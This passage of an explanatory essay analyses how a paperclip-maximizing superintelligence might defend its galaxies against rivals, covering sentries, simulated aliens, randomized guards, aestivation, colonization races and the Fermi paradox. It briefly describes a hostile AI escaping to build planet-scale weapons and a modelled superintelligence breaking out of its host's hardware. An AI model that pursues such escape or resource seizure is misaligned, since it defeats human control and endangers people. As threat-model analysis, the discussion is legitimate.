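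But a local decision doesn't have to involve thought. People pull a hand back from a hot stove before they feel any pain, because the signal only has to travel to the spinal cord and back. Animals cope with slow nerves by keeping simple machinery close to the danger. Similarly, the trading firms' programs have to be simple to be fast, and people work out the rules elsewhere, when they have time. Local minds are necessary only for a surprise that is too urgent to refer to anyone else and too unfamiliar for any prepared response.

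A maximizer might still put minds at its borders, because they would use so little power. If it gave a 20-watt computer to each of a hundred billion sentries, one for every star in a large galaxy, the computers would together use 2 trillion watts, a little over half of the world's present electricity supply. The galaxy gives off about 5 × 10²⁴ times as much. If the computers raised the chance of keeping the galaxy by even one part in a billion billion, they would be well worth their power.

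If a maximizer kept its sentries simple, it would probably do so for safety, since the savings would be trivial. A sentry that can think of new responses can also make new mistakes, and over billions of years the goals of distant copies might drift apart. A clever enemy might even persuade one to change sides, which is impossible with a simple device such as a mine.

### Predicting a rival

A maximizer could start studying its rivals long before it met any. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, suggest that an AI might simulate the history of life on Earth, partly to learn whether it should expect to meet other civilizations. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses an AI that simulates humans. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom says that advanced civilizations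 could probably run vast numbers of simulated histories.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* describes a larger project in which a superintelligence simulates evolution on many kinds of planets to find out what sorts of aliens there are. It might use an improved form of Monte Carlo tree search against an adversary. Game-playing programs use this method to choose moves by playing out many possible continuations, partly at random, and looking further into the ones that turn out well.

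Such a survey could take an enormous amount of computing. The grabby-aliens model gives about one expanding civilization per million galaxies. Most galaxies are small, and the average is 100 million stars, so that is about one civilization per 10¹⁴ stars. An AI that simulated randomly chosen planetary systems would have to run about 10¹⁴ simulations to see one such civilization arise. It could avoid most of this computing by starting each simulation after the hard steps, with complex life already in place. It would then learn what aliens tend to be like, but not how common they are.

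If the simulations were detailed enough, they would contain minds. Sotala and Gloor raise the subject because those minds might suffer. Most wild animals die young, and a faithful simulation of evolution would repeat their deaths. A maximizer trying to find out who might attack it could therefore fill its computers with living things, though this is not what most people who hope for a universe full of intelligence have in mind.

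Simulating rivals could also be dangerous for the maximizer. Another Arbital explainer, *distant SIs* ("SI" stands for superintelligence), advises designers to build AIs that don't think about alien civilizations at all, if possible. One reason is that an AI modeling a hostile superintelligence might create one inside its own hardware, and the model might then break out. That gives a maximizer a reason to keep its models of rivals crude.

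The general survey can end once further runs stop changing the results, but a model of a particular neighbor needs correcting whenever that neighbor does something unexpected. This work could continue for a very long time if the neighbor bargains, expands and reorganizes itself, but would soon end if the neighbor had settled into a fixed routine.

### Keeping up with weapons that nobody has built

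Under the principle of *minimum viable defense*, defenders must control enough resources to beat any weapon that somebody could build from the resources they left alone. The principle comes from thinking about AIs on Earth. Suppose police forces, armies and governments control defensive AIs but have no reason to send them into space. A hostile AI that escaped could use the resources there to build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or steer a large asteroid into the planet. The principle also has a version for science, in which defenders must discover enough to beat any weapon that could come from the discoveries they haven't made.

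One objection is that a huge, thin mirror is fragile, so defenders on Earth could wreck it with a small projectile. That might protect them against a nearby laser, but the hostile AI could build its weapons farther out and wait until it was strong enough.

A maximizer's largest resource outside its defenses would eventually be its paperclips. An enemy probe that landed among them would have plenty of steel for hulls and mirrors but would have trouble finding fuel, because iron releases no energy when it fuses or splits. An enemy could do far more damage with hydrogen that the maximizer hasn't yet used. As the maximizer finishes its work in a territory, it therefore gains protection without any thinking, because the territory becomes harder to use against it and less attractive to a rival that needs energy.

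The scientific version of the principle explains why a maximizer can't stop its research as soon as it knows how to make paperclips: a rival might discover something it hasn't. But the research can end at technological maturity, which may come early. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on civilizations that sleep, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suppose that a million years of development would be more than enough to master the basic laws of nature and their uses.

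A maximizer might find it hard to be sure that it had reached the end. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how slowly its confidence should grow. If n years have passed without a useful discovery, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

After 10 million years without a discovery, the chance of one in the next million years is about 9 percent, and after a billion years it is about 0.1 percent. These figures assume no knowledge of how common discoveries are, and a maximizer that understood physics well could become confident much sooner that another was unlikely. But with a million galaxies at stake, even a 0.1 percent chance would justify keeping some researchers at work, though a large research effort would have stopped being worthwhile long before.

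### Plans without a planner

A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. A maximizer could similarly work out its defenses while young, store the plans, build machines that match each alarm with a plan, and then turn the planners into paperclips.

How well this works depends on how many plans it needs. Suppose the right response to an attack depends on 100 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a certain sentry is still working, and every combination requires a different plan. That makes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, plans. If storing each one took only 1,000 carbon atoms, the whole set would weigh about 25,000 tons, a negligible amount for a civilization with a galaxy. With 200 facts, the set would weigh as much as 16 million Suns.

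Most combinations of facts don't need their own plan, just as a thermostat doesn't need a separate instruction for every temperature. But where the facts do interact, storing every answer soon becomes impossible, and working out only the answer needed takes far less matter. Thinking is useful in defense largely because it reduces this storage.

### A guard that rolls dice

A rival could study stored plans, but game theory shows that it can't always find a way around them. In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Suppose a territory has two approaches, a valuable one that leads to three galaxies and a minor one that leads to one. The defender has one guard, and an attacker that picks the unguarded approach gains everything there. The table gives the defender's average loss, in galaxies.

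| What the guard does | Attack on the valuable approach | Attack on the minor approach |
|---|---|---|
| Always guards the valuable approach | 0 | 1 |
| Always guards the minor approach | 3 | 0 |
| Guards the valuable approach with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

To find the last row, let p be the chance that the guard is at the valuable approach. An attack there gains 3(1 − p) on average, and an attack on the minor approach gains p. The two are equal when 3 − 3p = p, so p is 3/4 and the defender loses 0.75 on average whichever approach is attacked.

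The attacker can know this rule, have a perfect copy of the guard and be far more intelligent, and it will still gain no more than 0.75 on average, because it doesn't know the result of the next roll. A device that monitors a few radioactive atoms could make random choices with the right odds without thinking.

A brilliant guard couldn't do better than the device against the best possible attacker. If the attacker picks the valuable approach a quarter of the time, it gains 0.75 on average wherever the guard stands (3/4 × 1 if the guard is at the valuable approach, 1/4 × 3 if it is at the minor one). Intelligence helps the guard only when the attacker is predictable. If the attacker always went for the three galaxies, a guard that noticed would always be there and lose nothing, while the device would keep losing an average of 0.75 each time. But a guard that stops randomizing can be tricked,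 because the attacker might behave predictably for a while just to draw it away from the minor approach.

In a solved game, thinking helps a side only if its opponent makes mistakes, and two mature rivals might make hardly any. If one of them uses dice to choose its defensive moves, the other has no decisions to predict, so it has less reason to keep its own strategists.

### Why war may not be a solved game

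The dice work only if the defender has listed every approach. Suppose it missed a third one, worth two galaxies. The attacker can then gain two galaxies every time. If the defender had known, it could have guarded the approach worth three with probability 0.6 and the new one with probability 0.4, and no attack would have gained more than 1.2 galaxies on average. Rolling dice can't find the third approach, and finding it would save the defender 0.8 galaxies per attack.

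A change in the values is less serious. If the valuable approach becomes worth five galaxies, a device that keeps using the old odds can lose an average of 1.25 galaxies, while one that uses the correct new odds, 5/6, loses an average of 0.83. But the correction is simple arithmetic, so a machine could make it without understanding the war.

Both sides in a war can also gain from a settlement, so war isn't zero-sum. The safest rule for dividing guards among approaches doesn't help a maximizer decide whether to accept an offer, believe a threat or share a border galaxy. Those choices depend on what the other side wants, and may have no single correct answer even for perfectly rational players. For example, both sides might refuse to give way because each hopes the other will.

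Some contests are also too large for anybody to solve. Each side can only follow a strategy that seems good, and that strategy may contain a flaw. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program stronger than any professional by exploiting a weakness that another program had found in it. The Go program couldn't learn from its losses, so the same trick kept working. A maximizer that put identical, fixed guards around a million galaxies could lose those galaxies one after another in the same way. To prevent that, something has to notice the first loss, work out what went wrong and send out a correction.

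### Could a maximizer sleep behind automatic guards?

The thinkers that work out corrections don't have to be awake all the time. The paper by Sandberg and colleagues is about civilizations that shut down nearly everything and leave machines on watch. Their *aestivation hypothesis*, named after the way some animals sleep through the summer, is that advanced aliens exist but are sleeping until the universe gets colder, which is why astronomers don't see them.

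The reason for waiting comes from the physics of computing. Clearing one bit of memory takes at least

kT ln 2 joules

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A computer can avoid much of this by running its steps reversibly, but it still has to clear memory when it corrects errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to roughly 10⁻³⁰ of that, and it will get no colder. A joule would then clear 10³⁰ times as many bits. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of the Earth, used at that time, would power more computing than the whole observable universe could if a civilization burned it today.

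A sleeping civilization has to protect what it is saving. Sandberg and colleagues propose autonomous systems that would watch its territory, keep out invaders, stop young civilizations from launching self-copying probes and prevent parts of the sleeping civilization from waking early. If one system raised the alarm about a newcomer, others could converge on the newcomer from all sides. The number arriving each year would grow as the square of the time since the alarm, because the alarm would reach an ever larger shell of space.

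Such guards could last an extremely long time if they had spares. Suppose each copy of a guard has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in any million years, and the survivors then replace the lost copies. The chance of losing all five copies in the same million years is one in ten billion. Over a trillion years, the chance is about one in 10,000, and a sixth copy would reduce it to one in a million. Sandberg and colleagues note that a system that keeps adding spares, at a slower and slower rate, can have some chance of lasting forever. The calculation assumes that copies are lost independently, which fits accidents better than attacks, because an enemy that learns how to destroy one copy can do the same to the rest.

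In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) dispute the reason for sleeping. They argue that a civilization can put the disorder from its computing into anything that isn't yet maximally disordered, instead of having to dump it into the sky. If it has a hot object and a cold one, for example, it can run an engine on the temperature difference and use the engine to clear memory, leaving the disorder in the cold object. This works equally well at any date, and the universe now has plenty of hot stars and cold gas to use.

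In their model, waiting pays only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and has run it down to a single temperature. The number of bits it can then clear by letting the matter cool to the temperature of the sky is proportional to

R − 1 − ln R

where R is how many times hotter the matter is than the sky. If R is 10, this comes to 6.7. If the civilization waits until the sky has cooled so far that R is 1,000, it comes to 992, about 150 times as much. A civilization that didn't wait would get the 6.7 and almost nothing afterward, because its matter would just cool along with the sky.

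Bennett and colleagues add that the same reasoning covers any activity that uses up order, such as arranging matter into giant works of art. That would include making paperclips, but a paperclip maximizer would probably run out of matter before it ran out of places to put its waste heat. It would therefore have little reason to wait for the universe to cool, even at that late stage. A guard can't put off its thinking anyway, since the enemy decides when to attack.

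The physicists' reply disputes the reason for sleeping but doesn't address the guards. A maximizer could instead sleep because it has nothing left to work out. It could keep its strategists as dormant machines, which would use almost no energy, and have simple machines keep watch. Even 41 days' warning of a projectile would be plenty of time to start a computer, and a strategist that was already running couldn't stop a beam either.

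This is a serious problem for the argument from rivals, because a mind that might sleep for a billion years isn't standing cognition. But Sandberg and colleagues don't show that simple guards would be enough. The guards would have to recognize a young civilization, judge whether it was about to do damage, and hold off invaders as advanced as the guards' makers. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilization can hold its territory, which they consider plausible but hard to judge. An alarm can also fail to go off if nobody foresaw that kind of danger.

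One remedy would be to wake the sleepers regularly to check the records. If each of the galaxy's hundred billion sentries had a mind that woke for one year in every thousand, and they took turns, 100 million would be awake at any moment. A visitor would always find a mind thinking somewhere in the galaxy, though usually not within a few light-years.

### Scattered minds are safer but slower

A maximizer that kept some minds awake would have to decide where to put them. If Millidge is right, they would be safest in scattered, moving habitats. But a powerful mind works best when its parts are close together, because those parts have to exchange messages. The table shows how long a million messages would take if each had to wait for the one before.

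| Distance between the parts | Time for a million messages in a row |
|---|---|
| 1,000 kilometers | 56 minutes |
| The width of Jupiter | 5.5 days |
| One light-hour | 114 years |
| One light-year | 1 million years |
| The width of the Milky Way | 100 billion years |

Distance greatly slows a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, but it has little effect on work that divides into separate pieces. For example, a thousand habitats could each simulate different planets and compare the results at the end. Sandberg and colleagues make a similar distinction for a civilization as large as a supercluster of galaxies, where a message takes 326 million years to cross. Some civilizations could let each region carry on by itself, but one that had to update every region before each new step would get almost nothing done.

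Millidge points out that a maximizer couldn't avoid this danger by staying compact until it saw a threat and then scattering, because the first beam would arrive without warning. Computing also gives off heat, so a dense computing center would shine more brightly than its surroundings and show an enemy where to aim. Spare machines that were switched off and cold would be much harder to find. The danger is therefore a reason to keep minds small and inactive.

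Millidge's compromise is to use planet-sized computers on irregular orbits and beam power to them. According to the table, a mind the size of Jupiter could take a million steps in less than a week. It would be formidable by any human standard. The maximizer would give up the chance to join many such computers into a single faster or deeper mind, and it would have to accept that some might be lost.

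A young maximizer could do its hardest thinking before the first beam could reach it. Unless it has an enemy in its own galaxy, it has about 5 million years before anyone in Andromeda could see it and respond, which is five times as long as Sandberg and colleagues allow for mastering the laws of nature. It could spend those years in one dense core, finish most of its research, and then scatter. The minds it kept afterward would be shallower, but they would have much less left to discover.

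## Does competition reward intelligence, or speed and cheap copying?

In a race for empty space, the winner may be whoever leaves first, flies fastest or makes the most probes. The argument from rivals assumes instead that the better thinker wins. If that assumption is wrong, rivals would give a maximizer a reason to think less, because a young one that spent 5 million years on research might find that another AI had already taken the galaxies it wanted.

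### Burning the cosmic commons

The economist Robin Hanson, later the lead author of the grabby-aliens model, worked out in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) which colonists would end up at the front of a long expansion. In his model, ships called seeds land at "oases," such as stars, gather resources there and launch more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, and the model ignores what it would take to defend it. The model also assumes that technology has stopped changing. Colonies have different preferences, and each decides when to launch its seeds and how fast they should fly.

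The number of seeds from one colony that survive to reach a new oasis is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is what each seed uses up, and A is how many it must launch for one to survive.

Suppose a colony starts with one unit of resources and doubles its resources every year. Each seed takes one unit, and one seed in 1,000 survives the 20-year trip. A colony that waits 20 years can launch about a million seeds, of which about a thousand survive. A colony that waits only 10 years can launch 1,024, of which about one survives. But a lineage that waits 10 years completes a trip every 30 years, while one that waits 20 takes 40, so after 1,200 years the faster lineage is 10 trips ahead. Some of its members will stay where they land, multiply and fill the region behind the front before the slower lineage arrives. A lineage that waited only nine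 years would spread faster still, but on average only half a seed per colony would survive, so it would die out.

Whenever colonies at the front average more than one surviving seed, some lineage can leave a little sooner, pull ahead and still survive. Hanson concludes that the front stabilizes only when an average of one seed per colony survives. Colonies there put nearly everything they gather into ships that never arrive. He compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

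A colony at such a front would fall behind if it devoted resources to thinking that doesn't help it expand. If a colony in the example diverted a tenth of its growth to philosophy, it would need 11.1 years to gather 1,024 units. After a thousand trips with the same delay, its line of colonies would be 1,100 years behind.

A colony can benefit from stopping to think if the thinking improves its ships. Hanson shows that if seeds face a constant risk per light-year, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as hard to destroy. In the example, doubling the hardness would raise survival from one in 1,000 to about one in 32. If the tougher seeds took no more resources to make, the colony could leave after five years instead of 10 and make a trip every 25 years. A colony that stopped for a century to invent them would overtake its rivals 600 years after the pause began.

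The model holds technology fixed, so it leaves out this reward for research. It describes colonists who have already learned everything useful, which may well be true of AIs a few million years old. But Hanson finds that colonists have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the front, and he suggests that later models might apply this to research.

### Where the racers start

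A maximizer's colonies all want the same thing, so they have no reason to race each other. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) says that behavior at the frontier depends on how strongly the colonists coordinate. Selection shapes colonists that don't coordinate, while those that do face competitive pressure only from outsiders.

Wei Dai asked Hanson in 1998 whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors almost untouched. In his mailing-list reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

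A simple calculation suggests that outsiders put much less pressure on a maximizer than siblings would. Suppose two civilizations begin 800 million light-years apart, the spacing that follows from the grabby-aliens model, and both expand at 90 percent of light speed. Ignore the expansion of space. If one starts d years late, the point where they meet moves toward it by

0.9 × d / 2 light-years

It therefore loses 450,000 light-years out of 400 million by delaying a million years. If it uses that time to become 1 percent faster, it gains about 2 million light-years, more than four times what it lost.

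A small difference in speed matters much more between two AIs that leave the same planet than between an AI and aliens. If one of the two is 1 percent faster, it reaches everything 400 million light-years away about 4.4 million years before the other. If the first to arrive keeps what it finds, the slower AI gets almost nothing. A maximizer from Earth could therefore spend a long time on research before leaving if its only rivals were aliens, but it would need to hurry if another AI from Earth might be about to leave.

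### Locusts

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, discusses agents that might win a race because of what they want. He starts from the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is roughly that an agent with good values has no built-in disadvantage because it can copy whatever its rivals do. A paperclip maximizer and an agent that wants a happy universe could gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in what they finally use them for.

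The assumption may fail against what Carlsmith calls *locusts*, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, but a paperclip maximizer wouldn't, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. Two maximizers in a wasteful race could also agree to slow down, but locusts would have no reason to.

Carlsmith gives further reasons to worry. Agents that don't care whether their descendants share their values can save the resources that others use to keep their values fixed. Less cautious agents may act while others are still reflecting. If wanting growth for its own sake gives even a slight advantage, selection could gradually push ordinary agents toward it.

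He also gives reasons for doubt. Everyone may reach nearly the same top speed, and defenders may be able to hold what they take, though he is wary of people who feel sure of this. He admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose the most troublesome possible goal. The process that produces real competitors may never produce a locust. Competitors also have no single ranking. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

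The speed of light limits how much territory a locust can gain by expanding faster. If a maximizer's front already moves at 99 percent of light speed, a locust can be only about 1 percent faster, however many galaxies it burns. If the two started 800 million light-years apart, that advantage would move their border by 2 million light-years. Against a maximizer moving at 90 percent of light speed, a locust near light speed would move the border by 21 million light-years, about 5 percent of the distance the maximizer would otherwise have covered. Greenblatt, who thinks defense probably has the advantage, estimated in a comment on Carlsmith's talk that leaving locusts unchecked would lose perhaps 20 percent of the future's value on average.

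Carlsmith first suggested that locusts would have to be intelligent, because they have to build spaceships and would keep trying to become smarter. An audience member suggested that a superintelligence could use fewer resources by releasing a simple blight whenever it reaches a new galaxy. Carlsmith replied that the blight might have to fight clever opponents and solve new problems, but he accepted that a successful locust might not be superintelligent, depending on what else is competing.

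The blight shows how competition can reward intelligence without spreading it. One brilliant designer can produce a probe that a trillion simple factories copy, and each copy benefits from the designer's intelligence without being intelligent itself.

### Workers without inner lives

Competition might also keep intelligence while removing everything people value about having a mind. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines *uploads*, human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. An upload saves effort by outsourcing its arithmetic to a specialized module. Later it uses other modules to put its thoughts into words and manage its affairs. If an upload insists on doing these things itself, more efficient uploads gradually outcompete it.

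The result, Bostrom writes, could be a society with structures far more intricate and intelligent than any today, but with nobody in it who feels anything. In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only repetitive work. He doesn't predict either outcome. Splitting minds up may not be efficient, for example, if modules work well together only in something like a human mind. But he argues that evolution's past record gives little assurance about what it would favor among beings that can copy and rearrange their minds.

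Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether competition could remove consciousness. Consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself and the world, in which case even locusts would be conscious. A maximizer would have even less reason than Bostrom's uploads to protect consciousness, because it never wanted experiences for their own sake.

Bostrom also distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. A group can lose what it has, or it can keep all of it while others take a growing share of everything else. If held territory is as hard to take as Millidge believes, a slow and thoughtful civilization would be outcompeted in the second way, keeping its own galaxies while faster rivals took most of the empty ones.

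### Probes that eat other probes

Simulations have tested some of these ideas, though none has tested them all together. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, asked what would happen if copying errors turned some probes into predators that took others apart for materials. The simulation had 500 stars in a ring of the Milky Way, with probes traveling between neighbors. At each star, two equations of a kind that biologists use for foxes and rabbits set the numbers of prey, R, and predators, P. Leaving out travel, they are

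change in prey = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP

change in predators = eRP − mP

Here b is how fast prey copy themselves, K is how many prey a star can support, d is how fast predators destroy prey, e is how well predators turn prey into new predators, and m is how fast predators break down.

The populations at first rise and fall in cycles of about nine million years. If the values are the same at every star, the populations then settle at constant levels. Setting both rates of change to zero gives R = m/e and P = b(1 − R/K)/d. With Forgan's values, that means about 1,000 prey and 430 predators at a star that could support 20,000 prey. If prey copy themselves faster at some stars than at others, the total keeps rising and falling. Many prey survive in every version, so Forgan concludes that predators can't explain why astronomers see no probes.

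Prey survival is partly built into the equations. If predators became ten times better at turning prey into copies of themselves, the formula would still leave 100 prey per star, because numbers in such equations can fall very low but never reach zero. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) finds other shortcomings in Forgan's assumptions and models the probes again, but reaches the same conclusion about the empty sky. It also explains that a predator could arise when a large copying error leaves a probe unable to recognize its own kind, so that it treats them as raw material.

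An expanding front protects the prey as well. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that predators start behind the front and have to stop to copy themselves too. Predators that stopped less often might overtake the prey in one direction but couldn't wipe out the prey in all directions at once.

Forgan's simulation shows that rivalry between predator and prey probes can last for hundreds of millions of years even though no probe learns anything or outwits another. It doesn't test whether clever prey would do better.

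### A galaxy with gaps

Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024) simulated civilizations on 200 planets in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*. Each planet has a population, an environment and a level of technology. People improve technology. Technology and the environment support more people, but people and technology both wear the environment down. A planet with enough people and technology sends colonists to its nearest neighbor. If the neighbor is already inhabited, the colonists fight the inhabitants.

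The battles follow an equation from the engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which each side's losses depend on the other side's numbers and skill. The side with the larger value of

skill × numbers²

wins. In the researchers' example, 2,000 fighters with a skill of 0.3 face 3,000 with a skill of 0.1. The smaller side scores 1.2 million and the larger 0.9 million, so the smaller side wins, with 1,000 survivors. But numbers count much more than skill. A side with a tenth as many fighters needs a hundred times the skill just to draw level. If battles between probes worked this way, cheap copying would often beat good design.

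The simulations with two civilizations ended in three ways. When both started at about the same time, each took roughly half the galaxy. When one started earlier, it either wiped out the newcomer or left it a few planets. In the runs where the newcomer survived, it did so because the older civilization had stopped expanding around it. Some of the older civilization's colonies had used up their attempts to colonize, some had no planets near enough, and others were near planets where settlers kept dying out.

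Gaps like these are less likely around a paperclip maximizer. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer limited how many colonies each planet could send out. A civilization had to be allowed about three per planet to spread through the whole galaxy, and even then it later shrank and left large areas empty. A single civilization could hold the entire galaxy indefinitely only if there was no limit. A maximizer would have no reason to stop after three colonies, and it could use planets that would kill living settlers. The gaps show that a dominant civilization can leave weak neighbors alive if it loses interest in expanding, but a maximizer wouldn't lose interest.

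### What evolution among probes would need

Defenders of the argument from rivals can reply that intelligence wins in the end. A clever probe can improve its design, find a flaw in a simpler opponent or join an alliance. If probes vary and the better ones survive, intelligence should spread. A reader of the short story about A and D similarly expected that, among its last probes, those that put survival ahead of paperclips would kill the rest and a new cycle of life would begin.

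Another reader answered that evolution is an algorithm that works only if probes inherit differences, those differences affect their success, and there are enough generations. Otherwise, a population may stay the same or die out from accumulated errors. Even when these conditions are met, evolution may cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Programmers who try to make programs evolve often find that new forms soon stop appearing and the population settles into something dull.

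A maximizer could remove most inherited differences with error correction. Before a new probe starts up, its maker can compute a short code from the probe's entire program and compare it with the original's. A random error has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of leaving a 256-bit code unchanged. If a maximizer made 10⁵⁰ probes and every one had an error, the chance that even one passed the check would be about one in 10²⁷, provided the checking equipment worked.

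Longer trips can greatly reduce the number of generations. In Hanson's model, seeds make many short trips. To reach the edge of a territory 500 million light-years in radius, a line of probes needs 50 million generations if each trip is 10 light-years, but only 50 if each trip is 10 million light-years. *Space races* also contrasts Hanson's short trips with long-range colonization, which has few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an extreme case in which one solar system sends a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe then copies itself and sends probes to every star in that galaxy, so a line of probes would have only a handful of generations.

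Suppose one probe in a million inherits a change that gives it 1 percent more surviving descendants per generation. After 50 generations, probes with the change would make up 1.6 in a million. They would need about 1,400 generations to make up half the population.

A mutation that makes probes faster does better, but it still can't take over quickly. If it appears at one point on the front of a spherical territory, its descendants pull ahead there and spread slowly sideways. Measured from the center, the angle between the middle of their region and its edge grows to

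√(w² − 1) × ln(r/r₀) radians

where w is how many times faster they are and r/r₀ is how many times larger the territory's radius has become. If they are 1 percent faster and the radius grows tenfold, the angle is about 19 degrees, which covers less than 3 percent of the front.

But error correction can't remove every difference. Bostrom agrees that an advanced civilization could make its machines "evolution-proof" against random copying errors, but minds also change when they learn, grow or combine with others. He thinks that preventing all such changes might require a completely static society. People would hate that, but a paperclip maximizer might accept it. It could send out probes that never learn, or regularly reset those that do. Guards that can't learn are less flexible, so the safest way to stop them from evolving would also stop much of their thinking.

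### The race and the standoff

Much of the disagreement about what competition rewards comes from mixing up a race for empty galaxies with the standoff that follows once every galaxy has an owner.

| Trait | While galaxies are empty | After neighbors meet |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Decides who gets there first | Matters mainly for attacks and reinforcements |
| Research before launch | Pays if it makes ships faster or tougher | Pays until no useful inventions remain |
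| Thinking on the way | Achieves very little | Helps only envoys and attackers |
| Cheap copying | Fills a galaxy quickly | Provides sentries and spares |
| Saving resources | Can slow the front | Pays for defense |
| Understanding rivals | Rarely matters | Helps in bargaining and in spotting tricks |

In the grabby-aliens model, the race lasts roughly a billion years. The standoff that follows could last thousands of times as long, because the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years. A locust that had burned nine tenths of every galaxy it passed would enter the standoff with a tenth of the resources to fight with that a maximizer would have if it held the same number of galaxies and had saved everything.

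A maximizer can have both a fast front and a capable defense. Its probes can cross space with no mind running and carry the plans for one, which add almost nothing to the load. After landing, they can build as much intelligence as they need to defend the galaxy. Lines of probes that evolved toward speed might lose those plans, because carrying them wouldn't help at the front.

Natural selection would be weak during the standoff, because the rivals would be few and, if defense has the advantage, would rarely replace each other. Bostrom argues that a local power that holds back from competing will eventually lose out to rivals that don't, but this requires that the rivals can take what it has or expand into new territory. They could do neither once every galaxy was claimed and the borders were secure. A maximizer could then keep far more minds than it needed, or hardly any, and last just as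 long, provided its defenses still deterred attack.

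## What happens if no rivals exist or none can still arrive?

Defenses that deter attack are worth having only while somebody might attack. A maximizer might find no other civilization within reach. Even if it has neighbors on every side, the expansion of space will eventually carry them out of reach. In either case, it would have less reason to keep its defenses.

### How likely is it that nobody else is out there?

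In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has so many stars that it should have produced many civilizations even if each star had only a small chance of hosting intelligent life, but astronomers see none. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the puzzle comes from multiplying best guesses together as if they were certain.

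In the simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", a star must meet nine conditions to have a civilization. The probability of meeting each condition is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for all nine gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of having a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and about a 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of having none. Drawing each probability at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21 percent of the time. The average is still 100, but most of it comes from a minority of very crowded galaxies. If three of the nine probabilities are 0.01 and the rest are 0.1, the expected number falls to a tenth of a civilization.

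For a realistic estimate, they use the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to give the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect. The table shows the range for each factor. The middle values are halfway along each range on a logarithmic scale, so the middle of 1 to 100 is 10.

| Factor | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | 10 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 |
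| Suitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 |
| Fraction of suitable planets where life starts | Almost 0 to 1 | See below |
| Fraction of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 | 0.03 |
| Fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Years a civilization stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion | 1 million |

The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor. If the right molecules had to come together by blind search, life could take vastly longer than the age of the universe to start. Chemistry may have shortcuts, but nobody knows how much they speed up the search. Sandberg and colleagues therefore express the number of origins of life per suitable planet as a power of ten and use a bell curve for the exponent. The curve is centered on one origin per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

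A rough calculation shows why this matters. The middle values of the other six factors multiply to about 3,000. For us to be alone in the observable universe, the expected number of civilizations per galaxy must be below about 10⁻¹⁰, so life must start on fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁴ suitable planets. That is 13.5 powers of ten below the center of the curve, but only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and 39 percent of the curve lies below that point. The full simulation puts the chance that we are alone at 38 percent for the observable universe and 52 percent for the galaxy.

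These figures don't account for our failure to detect other civilizations. Hearing nothing from 1,000 nearby stars raises them only to 39 and 53 percent. If civilizations that could settle our part of the galaxy would have done so, the absence of settlers raises them to 85 and 99.6 percent. If every civilization hides in a way that we couldn't detect, finding none doesn't change the original figures.

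The main weakness is that the result depends heavily on the width of the curve. With a standard deviation of 5 powers of ten, the 38 percent would fall to about 1 percent. When the researchers instead drew each factor at random from other people's published estimates, they got 10 percent for the observable universe and 30 percent for the galaxy. Moving the center of the curve matters much less, since even if life started ten billion times as easily as they assumed, the curve would shift by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

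*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* supports the pessimists with a simpler model. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) Let b be the rate at which civilizations appear in each empty place, divided by the rate at which existing ones die out. Once births and deaths balance, the share of places with a civilization is

F = b / (1 + b)

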